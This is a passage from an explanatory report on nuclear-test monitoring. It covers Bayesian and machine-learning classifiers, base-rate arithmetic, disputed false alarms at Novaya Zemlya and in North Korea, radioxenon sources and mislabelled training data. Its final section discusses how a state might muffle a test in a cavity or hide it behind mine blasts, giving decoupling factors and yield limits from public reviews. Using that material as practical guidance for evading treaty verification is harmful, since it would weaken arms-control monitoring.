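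The IDC measured a somewhat smaller gain in its own evaluation. Over three months in 2012, its reviewed bulletin contained 7,898 events. The older program matched 5,921 of them and NET-VISA matched 6,814, so NET-VISA missed 45% fewer. The reduction was 55% after excluding 340 events that neither program could have matched because the station software had picked up too few of their signals. NET-VISA produced about 3% more unmatched events than the older program, but they made up a smaller share of its longer list. Some of the unmatched events were real but too weak to be included in the reviewed bulletin.

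NET-VISA still depends on the station software, so it can't use a signal too faint to trigger a detection. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a research model that works from the recordings themselves.

### A prior learned from earthquakes

NET-VISA learns mostly from natural events, which could make it worse at finding explosions. In *Trustworthy AI Systems*, Tomuta, the head of the IDC's software applications section, lists this as a risk of bias and asks how the organisation can avoid missing man-made events. The slide gives model design and targeted tests as answers.

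The model's design includes a location prior, which sets how likely events are in each place before the program examines any signals. In the 2013 version, 99.9% of this prior was based on where past events had occurred. The remaining 0.1% was spread evenly over the Earth so that the program could still detect an explosion where there had never been an earthquake. In such a place, the prior probability of an event was one-thousandth of what it would have been if the whole prior had been spread evenly.

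Strong signals can easily overcome that penalty. In an example near New Zealand that Arora and colleagues analyse, a single P-wave detection at either of two Australian stations multiplied the odds in favour of the event by at least 290,000. But the program might keep a faint event in an earthquake zone and delete one with the same signals in a quiet region, so it could miss a small test far from any fault.

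The version of NET-VISA that the signatory states' working group approved in 2025 uses "long term priors", according to the CTBTO. A few unusual weeks should therefore affect these priors less, but even decades of data contain very few nuclear tests.

### One test among 25,700 events

Suppose that analysts have removed all the phantoms, leaving about 25,700 real events a year. One more event is a hidden nuclear test. A classifier catches 95% of tests and has a false positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the seismic models described so far. It will probably flag the test, but it will also flag 1% of the other events, or 257. The chance that any one alarm is right is

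0.95 × 1 / (0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 25,700) ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.4%. The classifier is 99% accurate on harmless events, yet more than 99% of its alarms are false. The reason is the base rate, since there are 25,700 harmless events for every test.

The table shows what happens at other false positive rates, with the share of tests caught still at 95%:

| False positive rate | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is right |
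| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,570 | 0.04% |
| 2% | 514 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 257 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 26 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 2.6 | 27% |
| 0.0037% | 0.95 | 50% |

Hoggard's moment-tensor method, which mistook about one earthquake in 50 for an explosion, corresponds to the 2% row. For an alarm to be as likely right as wrong, the classifier could mistake only about one harmless event in 27,000 for an explosion. Showing with 95% confidence that a model has an error rate that low would take about 81,000 harmless events in a row without a false alarm, or a little over three years of data.

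One hidden test a year is a high assumption, given that states have carried out fewer than 12 known tests in three decades. With one hidden test every ten years, the chance that an alarm is a real test falls to about 0.04%. Screening out deep earthquakes raises that chance for the remaining events. Mine blasts lower it, because they are explosions and a seismic model may flag far more than 1% of them.

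The base rate can also be very different at a known test site. Suppose a site has 20 small earthquakes a year and a government expects one hidden test there every ten years. An alarm from the same classifier would then have a 32% chance of being right. A government that expected a test every year would put the chance at 83%, and one that expected a test every century would put it at about 5%. All three could use the same recording and model, and their estimates would differ only because they expected tests at different rates.

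### Adding a second and a third test

A second measurement can improve these chances a great deal. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the number of nuclear tests with the number of harmless events. Each alarm multiplies the odds by

share of tests flagged / share of harmless events flagged = 0.95 / 0.01 = 95

Starting from odds of 1 to 25,700, these are the results if every measurement is independent and has the same error rates:

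| Alarms in agreement | Odds of a nuclear test | Probability | False alarms left a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 25,700 | 0.004% | – |
| One | 1 to 271 | 0.4% | 257 |
| Two | 1 to 2.8 | 26% | 2.6 |
| Three | 33 to 1 | 97% | 0.03 |

Three mediocre measurements would thus give strong evidence, with a false alarm about once in 39 years. But requiring all three to agree means missing more tests. The chance that all three catch a real one is 0.95³, or about 86%, so the miss rate rises from 5% to 14%. If an agency instead responded when any one of the three raised an alarm, it would miss only about one test in 8,000 but face 763 false alarms a year.

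"Independent" here means that a harmless event mistaken for an explosion on one measurement is no more likely than any other harmless event to be mistaken for one on the next. But seismic measurements are often misleading for the same event, as first motion and the difference between mb and Ms can be for a shallow thrust earthquake. Several neural networks that have learned the same shortcut can also misclassify the same events.

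Suppose that each further measurement repeats a larger share of the false alarms that got past the previous ones, while still catching 95% of tests:

| False alarms repeated by each further measurement | Odds after two alarms | Odds after three alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent) | 1 to 2.8 | 33 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 28 | 1 to 3 |
| 50% | 1 to 142 | 1 to 75 |

At 10%, three alarms provide about as much evidence as two independent ones. At 50%, the third alarm adds very little. An analyst who multiplied the odds by 95 for each alarm would put them at 33 to 1 in favour of a nuclear test when they were 75 to 1 against.

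In *Reliable Real-time Seismic Signal/Noise Discrimination with Machine Learning* (2019), a convolutional network for earthquake early warning mistook only 0.48% of 75,000 noise recordings for nearby earthquakes, but that still meant 356 errors. The paper argues that requiring a second station to trigger would almost eliminate false alerts. This works well for noise at a single station, such as a passing lorry. But some of the errors came from distant earthquakes, whose waves reach neighbouring stations at nearly the same time and could cause false alerts at several of them together.

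Assuming that false detections are independent can produce extremely low estimates of the chance of a false alarm. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) puts the probability that false detections at three stations combine into a false event at about 3 in 10 trillion, if the detections occur at random times. In practice, a large earthquake can trigger stations around the world within minutes, and the tail of its signal can trigger them again. Detections then cluster in time, which makes coincidences much more common.

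Evidence from a different physical process is more likely to be independent. An earthquake with a high P/S ratio doesn't release radioxenon. Radioxenon has harmless sources too, but their releases are unrelated to what caused the seismic model's error. A matching radioxenon detection can therefore add more evidence than another neural network trained on the same seismograms.

Misses can also be correlated, because noise can make a small test's P/S ratio, surface waves and first motion all unusable at once. The chance of three alarms would then be far below 86%, so their absence would be weak evidence that no test took place.

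### What each mistake costs

Whether 257 false alarms a year is too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If an analyst reviews each one, that adds about one check per working day. If every alarm led to a public accusation, the system would soon lose credibility.

The costs determine where to set the threshold. Suppose that a model can run at either of two settings:

| Setting | Tests caught | False positive rate | False alarms a year |
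| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 99% | 5% | 1,285 |
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 26 |

If there is one hidden test a year, the sensitive setting lowers the chance of missing it by 19 percentage points but produces about 1,260 more false alarms. It is worth using only if missing a test is worse than roughly 6,600 false alarms (1,260 / 0.19). If each false alarm takes an analyst an hour, 6,600 of them would take one person about four years of work, a small effort for catching a nuclear test. If each one risks a diplomatic crisis, the strict setting is clearly better.

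*Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* describes a similar trade-off in the IDC's automatic processing, between missing a valid event and creating the false events that the software must produce to find it. The number of analysts limits how many false events the IDC can handle.

A monitoring agency does not need to use one threshold for every decision. In general, it makes sense to act on a suspicion when the probability that it is right exceeds

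cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

If missing a nuclear test is 1,000 times as bad as wasting an analyst's time on a check, an analyst should check any event with more than a 0.1% chance of being a test. A single alarm from the 1% classifier is enough, because it means the chance is about 0.4%. A public accusation requires a much higher probability. The threshold is 50% if a false accusation is as bad as leaving a real test unchallenged, and 90% if it is nine times as bad. Three independent alarms would pass either threshold, because together they mean a 97% chance of a test. If each measurement repeated 10% of the others' false alarms, the chance would be only 25%, which passes neither.

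## Which natural or harmless signals have been taken for nuclear tests?

In the best-documented false alarm, software located the event correctly, but people then misinterpreted it. In another case, the algorithms themselves produced a doubtful result. Experts still disagree about several of these events, which is a problem for machine learning because every training example needs a label.

### The Kara Sea, August 1997

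On 16 August 1997, an event of about magnitude 3.5 shook the floor of the Kara Sea off Novaya Zemlya, the Russian Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, a front-page Washington Post story (Smith, 1997), reports that within about an hour, computers at a prototype of the IDC in Arlington, Virginia, had placed the event at sea and ruled out the test site.

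Two days later the CIA warned policymakers that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test. Its analysts had some reason for suspicion, because satellite photographs showed equipment going into the ground at the test site and the event had happened close to 5 a.m. local time, consistent with the punctuality of past Russian tests. A committee of about ten specialists discarded the signals from stations in Russia and Sweden because it considered their sensors poorly calibrated. It concluded that the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

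The alert left out that uncertainty. It placed the event at the test site and gave the coordinates of an old nuclear test, an error that intelligence officials could not explain. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and in late August the US government publicly described the event as having "explosive characteristics". Norwegian scientists had already told the Pentagon that the event was offshore. The committee accepted this in early September, but the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear explosion, according to Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997).

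People made these mistakes. The committee threw out data that would have helped to locate the event, and someone put the wrong coordinates in the alert. Accounts of the computer analysis differ a little. *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997* (Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues, 1997) reports that the centre's initial analysis allowed for a location on land and found explosion-like signals. But it also reports that the automatic location was only a few tens of kilometres from the paper's best estimate, which was a good result given that the nearest array was under repair and only three primary stations had detected the event.

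### Was it an earthquake?

In *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, a commentary in Nature, Richards and Kim (1997) argued that the event could only have been an earthquake. The sea there is about 400 metres deep, and nobody could have prepared an underground test without a large, visible drilling operation. At a station in northern Finland, the delay between the P and S waves was about eight seconds longer than for a 1990 nuclear explosion at the test site. If P waves travel at about 8 km a second on this route and S waves at 4.6, each extra kilometre adds 0.09 seconds to the delay. The event was therefore about 85 km farther from the station than the explosion was, close to the 79 km difference between the distances that Richards and Kim give.

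They also pointed to a low P/S ratio and to a smaller shock about four hours later. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, but any aftershock of a small nuclear explosion on Novaya Zemlya would be too weak to detect. The automatic systems nearly missed the smaller shock, registering only its P wave at one station in the region. Analysts at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, found the S wave by looking through the recordings.

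Seismologists in the United States, Britain, Norway and Canada had largely agreed that the event was an earthquake, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But a group led by NORSAR did not accept that the P/S ratio proved it. Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and colleagues (1998), in *Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region*, showed that two sensors less than 30 km apart had recorded P/S ratios differing by a factor of four for the same nuclear explosion. At another sensor, the ratio for Novaya Zemlya explosions rose steadily with magnitude, from 3.8 to 6.0. Richards and Kim had compared this small event with much larger explosions, so its low ratio might partly reflect its size. The NORSAR group had measured the ratio at lower frequencies, where it is less good at separating earthquakes from explosions, but thought that the same effect could exist at higher frequencies.

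Most archived explosions are large and have high P/S ratios. If small explosions have lower ratios, a classifier trained on this archive could mistake them for earthquakes.

A panel described in the CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997) found that the event was almost certainly not nuclear, but that experts could not tell from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. Stronger evidence came when Schweitzer and Kennett's *Comparison of Location Procedures* (2007) estimated a depth of about 10 to 30 km, far below any nuclear test, and concluded that the event was most likely an earthquake. In 1998, Schweitzer and others had called its source unresolved.

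### A quarry blast with no quarry

On 31 December 1992, a seismic event of about magnitude 2.5 occurred on Novaya Zemlya, close to the nuclear test site. *Applications of Generalized Likelihood Ratio Tests to Seismic Event Identification* (Fisk, Gray and McCartor, 1993) used a statistical method to compare its P/S ratios with those of three nuclear explosions from the site, 53 quarry blasts on Russia's Kola Peninsula and 29 earthquakes, and classified it as a quarry blast. Two other teams used neural networks, which also classified it as a quarry blast, one of them with very high confidence. But the Russian defence ministry's seismological service looked into the event and reported that there had been no blasting on the test range that day.

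Distance may explain the result. The quarry blasts were 200 to 300 km from the station and most of the earthquakes were 400 to 500 km away, while the waves from Novaya Zemlya had travelled about 1,000 km. S waves seem to fade faster than P waves in this region, so the P/S ratio rises with distance. If it doubled every 500 km, an earthquake with a ratio of 0.5 at 450 km would have a ratio of about 1.07 at 1,000 km and could look like a blast.

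Fisk and colleagues raised this possibility themselves, and their data give it some support. Their method had the most trouble separating the event from five earthquakes near Spitsbergen, which were about as far from the station as the event was. At their chosen significance level of 2.5%, they could not reject the hypothesis that the event belonged with those five. The team behind the neural network, which gave a more confident result, also had doubts because several of the network's input measurements were typical of earthquakes.

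Comparing the event with the three nuclear explosions avoids the problem of distance, because their waves had taken almost the same route as the event's. The comparison suggested that the event was unlike the explosions, but three is a very small sample, and all three were much larger. Skorve (1994), in *The 31 December 1992 seismic event on Novaya Zemlya*, studied satellite images of the area. According to its introduction, the event's location and nature were very uncertain, and it may well have been a small earthquake.

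Another event, on 13 June 1995, had a magnitude of 3.5. Ringdal (1996), in *The seismic event on Novaya Zemlya 13 June 1995*, put it at least 100 km from the testing grounds but could not classify it. Standard screening would not have settled the case either. The event's surface-wave magnitude was only 2.4, which is 1.1 lower than 3.5. That difference is well above the 0.64 in the IDC's present rule, so the rule would have kept the event as a possible explosion.

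By 1998, Ringdal and Kremenetskaya's group had listed eight events below magnitude 5 near Novaya Zemlya since 1980. One was a nuclear test, one a chemical explosion of 974 tonnes, and one presumably an earthquake. The other five had no agreed cause, so a classifier for small events in the area would have had three labelled examples to train on.

### Blasts, collapses and shaken ground

Mine blasts are the most common look-alikes. They are explosions near the surface, so a model that recognises the physics of an explosion should label them as explosions. Many can be told apart from nuclear tests because the mine fires a row of charges one after another to break the rock efficiently, which spreads the signal out in time. A blast from a single large charge lacks this clue.

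Separating blasts from earthquakes is easier for machine learning because examples of both are plentiful, but it doesn't show which blasts are nuclear. In a conference abstract, Goddard, Saikia and colleagues (2025) describe training XGBoost, a model that builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. They used data from a Moroccan research centre on 260 mining events and 161 others around one station. They report a high level of success, and the ratio of P waves to a strong kind of S wave in the Earth's crust already separated the two groups quite well.

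Shallow earthquakes can also pass for explosions, since their depth doesn't rule one out and their first motions and surface waves can mislead.

An underground nuclear test leaves a cavity in the rock, and its roof may collapse minutes or even months later. People could easily mistake the resulting shallow shock at a known test site for a second test. The collapse after North Korea's September 2017 test had a P/S ratio like an earthquake's, so a simple classifier might correctly call it harmless but mistake it for an earthquake. Training a model to recognise collapses is much harder. Tibi's *Discrimination of Seismic Events (2006 to 2020) in North Korea* includes only one collapse, alongside the tests and 15 earthquakes, two of them labelled "probable".

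The 2017 test also disturbed the rock around it. In *Location and Identification of Seismic Events Around North Korean Nuclear Test Site*, Kim, Schaff and Richards (2018) located at least 13 small events near the site after the explosion. The first was the presumed collapse, and the others had magnitudes between 2.3 and 3.6. An explosion can trigger such earthquakes by changing the stress on nearby faults, sometimes long afterwards. Seismologists have reported nearly 1,400 earthquakes around the site since 2017.

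These earthquakes happen where a government would most readily believe that a new test had taken place. A classifier that mistook only 1% of them for explosions would have raised about 14 false alarms. But they are also unusually good training data, because a model can't separate them from the six tests by region alone.

### Lop Nor in 2022 and Semnan in 2024

An earthquake near a nuclear test site can be identified correctly. On 27 February 2022 one struck near Lop Nor, where China used to test its nuclear weapons. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (2022) examines how well stations could detect the event, locates it and identifies it as an earthquake. The case is useful for checking a classifier because the location alone would suggest a nuclear test. The earthquake can also be compared with other events near the site, including in the dispute over what happened there in June 2020.

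The earthquake of about magnitude 4.5 in Iran's Semnan province on 5 October 2024 was even easier to identify, but it caused far more public suspicion. It came four days after Iran had fired missiles at Israel, and social media users soon claimed that Iran had tested a nuclear bomb. Seismologists who examined the recordings found an ordinary earthquake, in a country where earthquakes are common.

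The IMS measured North Korea's first nuclear test at magnitude 4.1, so an explosion the size of the Semnan earthquake would have produced a strong signal at stations in many countries. The rumour arose because people connected the earthquake with a political crisis before they had seen any analysis, not because a classifier was working at the limit of what it could detect.

### Xenon from reactors and isotope plants

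Seismic look-alikes would matter less if radioactive gas always showed whether an explosion was nuclear. But most of the radioxenon that the IMS detects comes from civilian nuclear facilities. Its stations measure four forms, which decay at very different rates (the "m" marks a nucleus with extra energy):

| Isotope | Half-life |
| --- | --- |
| Xenon-131m | 11.8 days |
| Xenon-133 | 5.2 days |
| Xenon-133m | 2.2 days |
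| Xenon-135 | 9.1 hours |

In 2014, about a third of 10,662 samples from 23 IMS stations contained detectable xenon-133. The largest sources are plants that make isotopes for medical scans. They dissolve irradiated uranium to extract the isotopes, which releases the xenon inside. One such plant can release between 10¹² and 10¹³ becquerels a day (a becquerel is one radioactive decay per second). A one-kiloton underground test that leaked 0.1% of its xenon-133 after three days would release about 10¹³ becquerels. The amount of gas detected at a station downwind may therefore not be enough to distinguish a test from a plant.

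The mixture of isotopes gives more information about the source. In a power reactor, fuel stays in place for months or years, so the longer-lived isotopes build up while xenon-135 keeps decaying. *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (De Geer, 2012) gives a typical ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 of 0.3 to 0.5 for a power reactor. An explosion produces its xenon all at once, and the ratio can start out hundreds of times higher. Xenon from medical isotope plants is harder to distinguish from a bomb's because the plants irradiate uranium for only a few days and process it soon afterwards, so the xenon is also young and its isotope mixture can be closer to that of an explosion.

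The ratio also changes quickly as the gas travels:

ratio after t hours = starting ratio × (1/2)^(t / 9.86)

Suppose that an explosion's gas leaves the ground with a ratio of 100. The ratio falls to 0.63 after three days and 0.12 after four, passing through the range for reactors between those two points. If the gas seeps out weeks after a test, the xenon-135 will have decayed away. Analysts can then compare the three longer-lived isotopes if the sample contains enough of each to measure.

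The IDC sorts xenon samples into three levels. Level A means that a sample contains no detectable xenon, level B that the amount is within the lower three quarters of what the station usually records, and level C that it is higher. This works well at a remote island station, but near an isotope plant, a small leak from a nuclear test could easily be classed as level B.

### Machine learning on radionuclide data

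Researchers have tried to do better with machine learning, but they face the same shortage of examples as in seismology. *Can artificial intelligence help detect nuclear explosions?*, Scarinci's poster for the CTBTO, reviews two attempts. In the first, from 2010, researchers took a year of real xenon measurements from Ottawa and created explosion examples by adding synthetic signals based on data from the Nevada Test Site. Five standard algorithms classified between 83% and 98.9% of the samples correctly. Ottawa was a demanding test location because an isotope plant at nearby Chalk River was then the world's largest source of radioxenon. But the explosion signals were synthetic, so the best score may partly reflect how easy they were to spot.

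The second attempt, from 2012, used one-class models, which learn what normal background looks like and flag anything unusual. In principle, this suits nuclear monitoring because the models can be trained without examples of explosions. But on simulated data, the average AUC was only between 0.5 and 0.6, little better than guessing. The results improved when the models took wind patterns into account, which makes sense because an amount of xenon that is ordinary when the wind blows from a reactor is suspicious otherwise.

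A much larger project used real IMS data for a different task. Milbrath, Hagen and Svinth (2025), in *Particulate Filters from the IMS Based on Machine Learning*, collected more than 200,000 gamma-ray spectra, which show the energies of radiation from dust on the stations' filters. They trained a model to identify the station each spectrum came from. Its balanced accuracy was 95%, which is the average of the success rates for each station, so that stations with many spectra don't dominate the result. Guessing among about 70 stations would give 1.4%.

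The model is useful for finding anomalies. If a spectrum from one station looks as though it came from another, the data may be corrupted or the air may contain something unusual, and an analyst can check. The model does not detect nuclear tests, and the spectra contain no xenon measurements.

The high accuracy is also a warning for anyone training a model to recognise explosions. Milbrath and colleagues found that their model relied partly on the radioactive substances on the filter and partly on the detector's electrical characteristics. If most of the positive examples for an explosion classifier came from two stations in Japan, the classifier could score well by recognising those stations' detectors, much as a seismic classifier could score well by recognising the region a seismogram came from.

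### North Korea, May 2010

Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or the substances it decays into, in air that had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. De Geer, a Swedish radionuclide specialist, argued that the measurements fitted a small, unannounced nuclear test on about 11 May, but others disputed his claim.

The argument rested partly on xenon measured at Geojin, near the North Korean border. The ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 there was about 4, roughly ten times that of a power reactor. Calculated back 59 hours to the morning of 11 May, the ratio would have been about 260. The measured figures had become public through a South Korean legislator, and De Geer had to estimate their uncertainties.

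The other part was barium-140, which appeared on filters at Okinawa in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia. Neither station had recorded it before. A reactor accident can release barium, but it would also release iodine and other substances, which were missing here. De Geer proposed that the barium began as xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of under 14 seconds. The gas would have had to escape almost immediately, leaving the other products behind in the rock, and then decay into barium in the open air.

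Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so the ratio of the two can be used to estimate when the event happened. De Geer's result was 06:00 universal time on 11 May, with a range from the start of 10 May to the end of 11 May. Without a correction for gamma rays that strike the detector at the same moment, the start of the range would have moved by more than three and a half days.

An explosion should also have shaken the ground, but nobody had reported a seismic signal. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched for one with a correlation detector, a program that slides the recording of a known test along new data and calculates how closely the two match. When they used the 2006 test to look for the 2009 one, the match peaked at 0.20, far above the background. On the five days that De Geer's scenarios suggested, two of them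 in May, it never exceeded 0.07. They concluded that no explosion larger than about a tonne of TNT took place near the test site on those days, unless something had weakened its signal.

Richards thought the claim itself was dangerous. "There could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war," he said in State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site.

The two days in May were the 10th and 11th. In 2015 the Chinese seismologists Zhang and Wen reported a tiny event near North Korea's test site on 12 May 2010, with a magnitude of about 1.4. They classified it as a nuclear explosion from its P/S ratios and estimated a yield of about 3 tonnes. The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* points out that a much larger explosion, of at least several tens of tonnes, seemed necessary to explain the radioactivity. Supporters of the claim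 proposed that a cavity had muffled the explosion.

Other evidence was weak. *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015), an analysis on 38 North, a website about North Korea, reported that satellite images were inconclusive. De Geer had also cited a North Korean newspaper report of 12 May about success with nuclear fusion, but news of that announcement first appeared more than seven hours before the tremor.

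In *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, Richards and colleagues then examined the tremor using recordings newly available to them and placed it between 4 and 10 km southwest of the 2009 test. They trained a linear discriminant function, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, on known earthquakes and explosions. It multiplies each measurement (here P/S ratios at different frequencies) by a weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. The tremor looked more like an earthquake than an explosion, according to the Seismological Society of America's press release, *North Korean seismic event of May 2010 likely was earthquake* (2016). Its signals were about 3,000 times smaller than those of the 2013 and 2016 tests.

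A later paper, *Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence*, places the same tremor within 2 km of the 2009 test and again supports the view that it was a nuclear explosion. For comparison, the study assembled reference earthquakes and explosions using a machine-learning phase picker, a program that marks when P and S waves arrive, and checked the locations against satellite images.

The tremor seems more likely to have been an earthquake, because a nuclear test of 3 tonnes would be a strange thing to carry out and would hardly account for the radioactivity. But an earthquake does not explain the barium. Richards pointed out that an on-site inspection could resolve such a conflict if the treaty were in force. Experts who trained their methods on similar data reached opposite conclusions about the tremor.

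### How a wrong label gets into training data

A researcher who builds a training set has to decide how to handle an event like this. Most classifiers accept only the labels "explosion" and "earthquake", which leave out the dispute. The label is then copied from one catalogue to the next, and later users may never learn that anyone questioned it.

Fisk and colleagues measured how a few wrong labels affect a method for distinguishing blasts from earthquakes. In recordings of ten earthquakes and 13 quarry blasts from the Vogtland region in central Europe, the method recognised every blast as different from the earthquakes. When they deliberately labelled two of the blasts as earthquakes, it missed two of the remaining 11, or 18.2%. In a second region, two wrong labels raised the share of missed blasts from 3.8% to 13.7%.

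Suppose that ten earthquakes have an average P/S ratio of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a program flags any event more than two standard deviations above the average, which puts the threshold at 0.7. Adding two blasts with a ratio of 1.0 to the earthquakes raises the average to 0.58 and the standard deviation to 0.21, which moves the threshold to 1.0. The program would then treat a blast with a ratio of 0.9 as an earthquake, although it would have flagged the same blast before.

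The 2010 tremor could cause the opposite error. If a researcher added it to North Korea's six declared tests, one in seven "nuclear explosions" from the country would have a disputed label. If the tremor was really an earthquake, the model would learn to classify similar earthquakes as explosions. Each station's recording counts as a separate example, so with 20 recordings and three altered copies of each, one wrong label would produce 80 wrong examples.

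Wrong labels also distort the evaluation. A model that correctly identified all six declared tests and classified the tremor as an earthquake would score either 100% or 86% on the seven North Korean events, depending on whose label the researcher used.

Machine learning can add wrong labels of its own. Goddard and colleagues used their trained model to identify the sources of about 428 further events. This is a reasonable way to sort a catalogue, but a later model trained on those labels will learn the first model's mistakes as if they were correct.

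Researchers can catch some of these errors by removing one event at a time and testing whether it fits the rest of its group. Fisk and colleagues found all four of their planted blasts this way, although they found one only after removing another. They expected the method to work if no more than about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The method can flag an odd event, but someone still has to find out what it was. The safest course for the five unexplained shocks near Novaya Zemlya is to leave them out of the training data and see how the trained model classifies them.

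## Could a state muffle a test or hide it behind an earthquake?

Unlike most of the cases above, a secret test would involve a deliberate attempt to fool the monitors. The public debate has centred on two ways of doing this. Decoupling muffles the explosion by setting it off in an underground cavity. Masking hides the explosion's signal behind a stronger one, such as that of an earthquake or a mine blast. Both effects are real for small explosions, but the evidence that either could hide a test of a kiloton or more is weak, although a test that stayed hidden would not appear in the evidence.

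### What a cavity does to the waves

A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it, sending out strong seismic waves. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas, and the rock flexes and springs back without permanent damage. Seismologists call such an explosion fully decoupled, although some waves still leave the site.

The decoupling factor measures how much weaker these waves are:

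decoupling factor = wave strength when coupled / wave strength when decoupled

Weakening seismic waves by a factor of 70 lowers the magnitude by log₁₀(70), or about 1.85. If wave strength is proportional to yield, a one-kiloton explosion would then look like one of about 14 tons.

Scientists have argued about decoupling since 1959, with very little data. Only three nuclear tests are publicly known to have been substantially decoupled, according to the US National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a review of how well the treaty could be verified. Nobody has precisely determined the decoupling factor for one of them, a small US test in 1985 called Mill Yard.

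### Sterling and Azgir

In 1966 the United States set off a 380-ton device called Sterling in Mississippi, in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear test. The cavity weakened the seismic signal by a decoupling factor of about 72, and a figure of 70 has come up in the debate ever since. The National Research Council rejects the conclusion, sometimes drawn from this figure, that a 70-kiloton bomb could pass for a one-kiloton bomb and escape detection. It calls the claim "doubly false" because nobody could fully decouple so large a bomb and the IMS would detect a one-kiloton signal anyway.

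The Soviet Union tried a much larger explosion in 1976 at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan. At 8 to 10 kilotons, it was too powerful for its cavity and was only partly decoupled. Stations as far away as Canada recorded it, and its magnitude was 4.06. News reports at the time described it as a decoupled nuclear test.

In 1971 a coupled explosion of 64 kilotons at the same spot had a magnitude of 6.06, which was 2.0 higher than that of the explosion in the cavity. Its waves were therefore 100 times as strong, although its yield was only 6.4 to 8 times as large. By this rough calculation, the cavity weakened the waves by a factor of about 12 to 16, close to the 12 to 15 in the review. Adushkin, Kitov and colleagues (1993), in *Seismic efficiency of decoupled nuclear explosions*, also calculated a decoupling factor from wave strengths, using stations at local to teleseismic distances.

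Computer models overestimated how well a cavity would muffle each test. Before Sterling, a calculation predicted that the cavity would reduce the seismic signal by a factor of about 125, but the measured factor was 72. Researchers later adjusted their models to match Sterling, and the adjusted models gave a factor of 50 to 65 for Azgir, roughly four times the measured value. A state that trusted these models would have produced a stronger seismic signal than it expected. A network trained on simulated decoupled tests could reproduce such errors, and only two decoupled nuclear tests have been measured well enough to check it against.

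Other published estimates are between or near the results of those two tests. Chemical explosions of up to about ten tons have given reductions by a factor of 20 to 40. Thorne Lay, a seismologist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, put the reduction at a factor of ten "or even a little bit larger" in Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here’s how we’d know*. *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP, uses a factor of at least 20 to 40.

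This spread can also lead to false accusations. Suppose a station records a signal like that of a 14-ton coupled explosion. The source could be an explosion of that size, a decoupled test of around 170 to 210 tons if Azgir's factor applies, or a decoupled test of one kiloton if Sterling's does. Anyone who already suspects decoupling can attribute a small tremor to a much larger explosion by choosing a high factor.

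### The yields that reviewers thought a state could hide

By 2012, experts generally agreed that decoupling was impractical above 10 kilotons but disagreed about smaller tests. The National Research Council's seismologists argued that fully decoupled tests of 1 to 10 kilotons were not credible for the countries that worried the United States, and that existing networks would probably detect them. They thought a state trying to avoid detection in North Korea or at the established test sites in Russia, China, India and Pakistan would stay below about half a kiloton, because it could not count on a decoupling factor as high as Sterling's.

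That is a judgement by specialists, since nobody has tried to detect a decoupled nuclear test with a modern network. The review's conclusions are also much firmer for a 10-kiloton test than for a 100-ton one, though the treaty bans both equally.

### How a muffled test could come to light

A cavity muffles only the seismic waves, and containing the radioactive gas may be harder. An ordinary underground test melts the surrounding rock, but a decoupled explosion doesn't, so most of the methods countries developed for keeping gas underground are of little use, and the National Research Council considered leaks far more likely. After Mill Yard, clearing the air from the tunnel released 5.9 curies of radioactivity into the atmosphere. In 2012, detectors were picking up xenon at much lower concentrations than a decade earlier.

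Digging the cavern could also expose the plan, because the state has to dispose of the excavated material and satellite radar can measure slight movements of the ground above. Paul Richards, the Columbia University seismologist who disputed the claim of a North Korean test in 2010, doubted in State of the Planet that a state could dig a cavern large enough to hide a test from modern networks and keep the cavern secret.

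Satellite images don't always help, though. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared commercial images from before and after the decoupled test that the United States says China carried out. They found no significant change in the tunnel area they examined, which neither supports nor refutes the claim.

A bomb may also turn out more powerful than its designers expect. Rodgers and Bermudez cite Coulomb-C, a US safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly yielded 500 tons and forced people to evacuate part of the Nevada site. In a cavity, such a surprise would make a test easier to detect both because the explosion is larger and because the overloaded cavity muffles it less. If the yield were five times what the designers planned and the cavity's decoupling factor dropped from 70 to 14, the waves would be 25 times as strong as planned,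 a difference of 1.4 units of magnitude.

Developing a new weapon may take several tests, and each adds to the risk of being caught. If each test had an independent 20% chance of exposure, a state that carried out five would have a 67% chance of being caught at least once.

### Mine blasts as cover

Mining companies set off explosions of hundreds or even thousands of tons, but they fire the charges one after another, so the P waves are only about as strong as those from a single small charge in the series. A nuclear device releases its energy all at once, so a mining blast could hide only a very small one. The National Research Council is not quite consistent about how small. One passage puts the limit at roughly 20 to 60 tons for the largest routine blasts, while the summary gives a few hundred tons or less.

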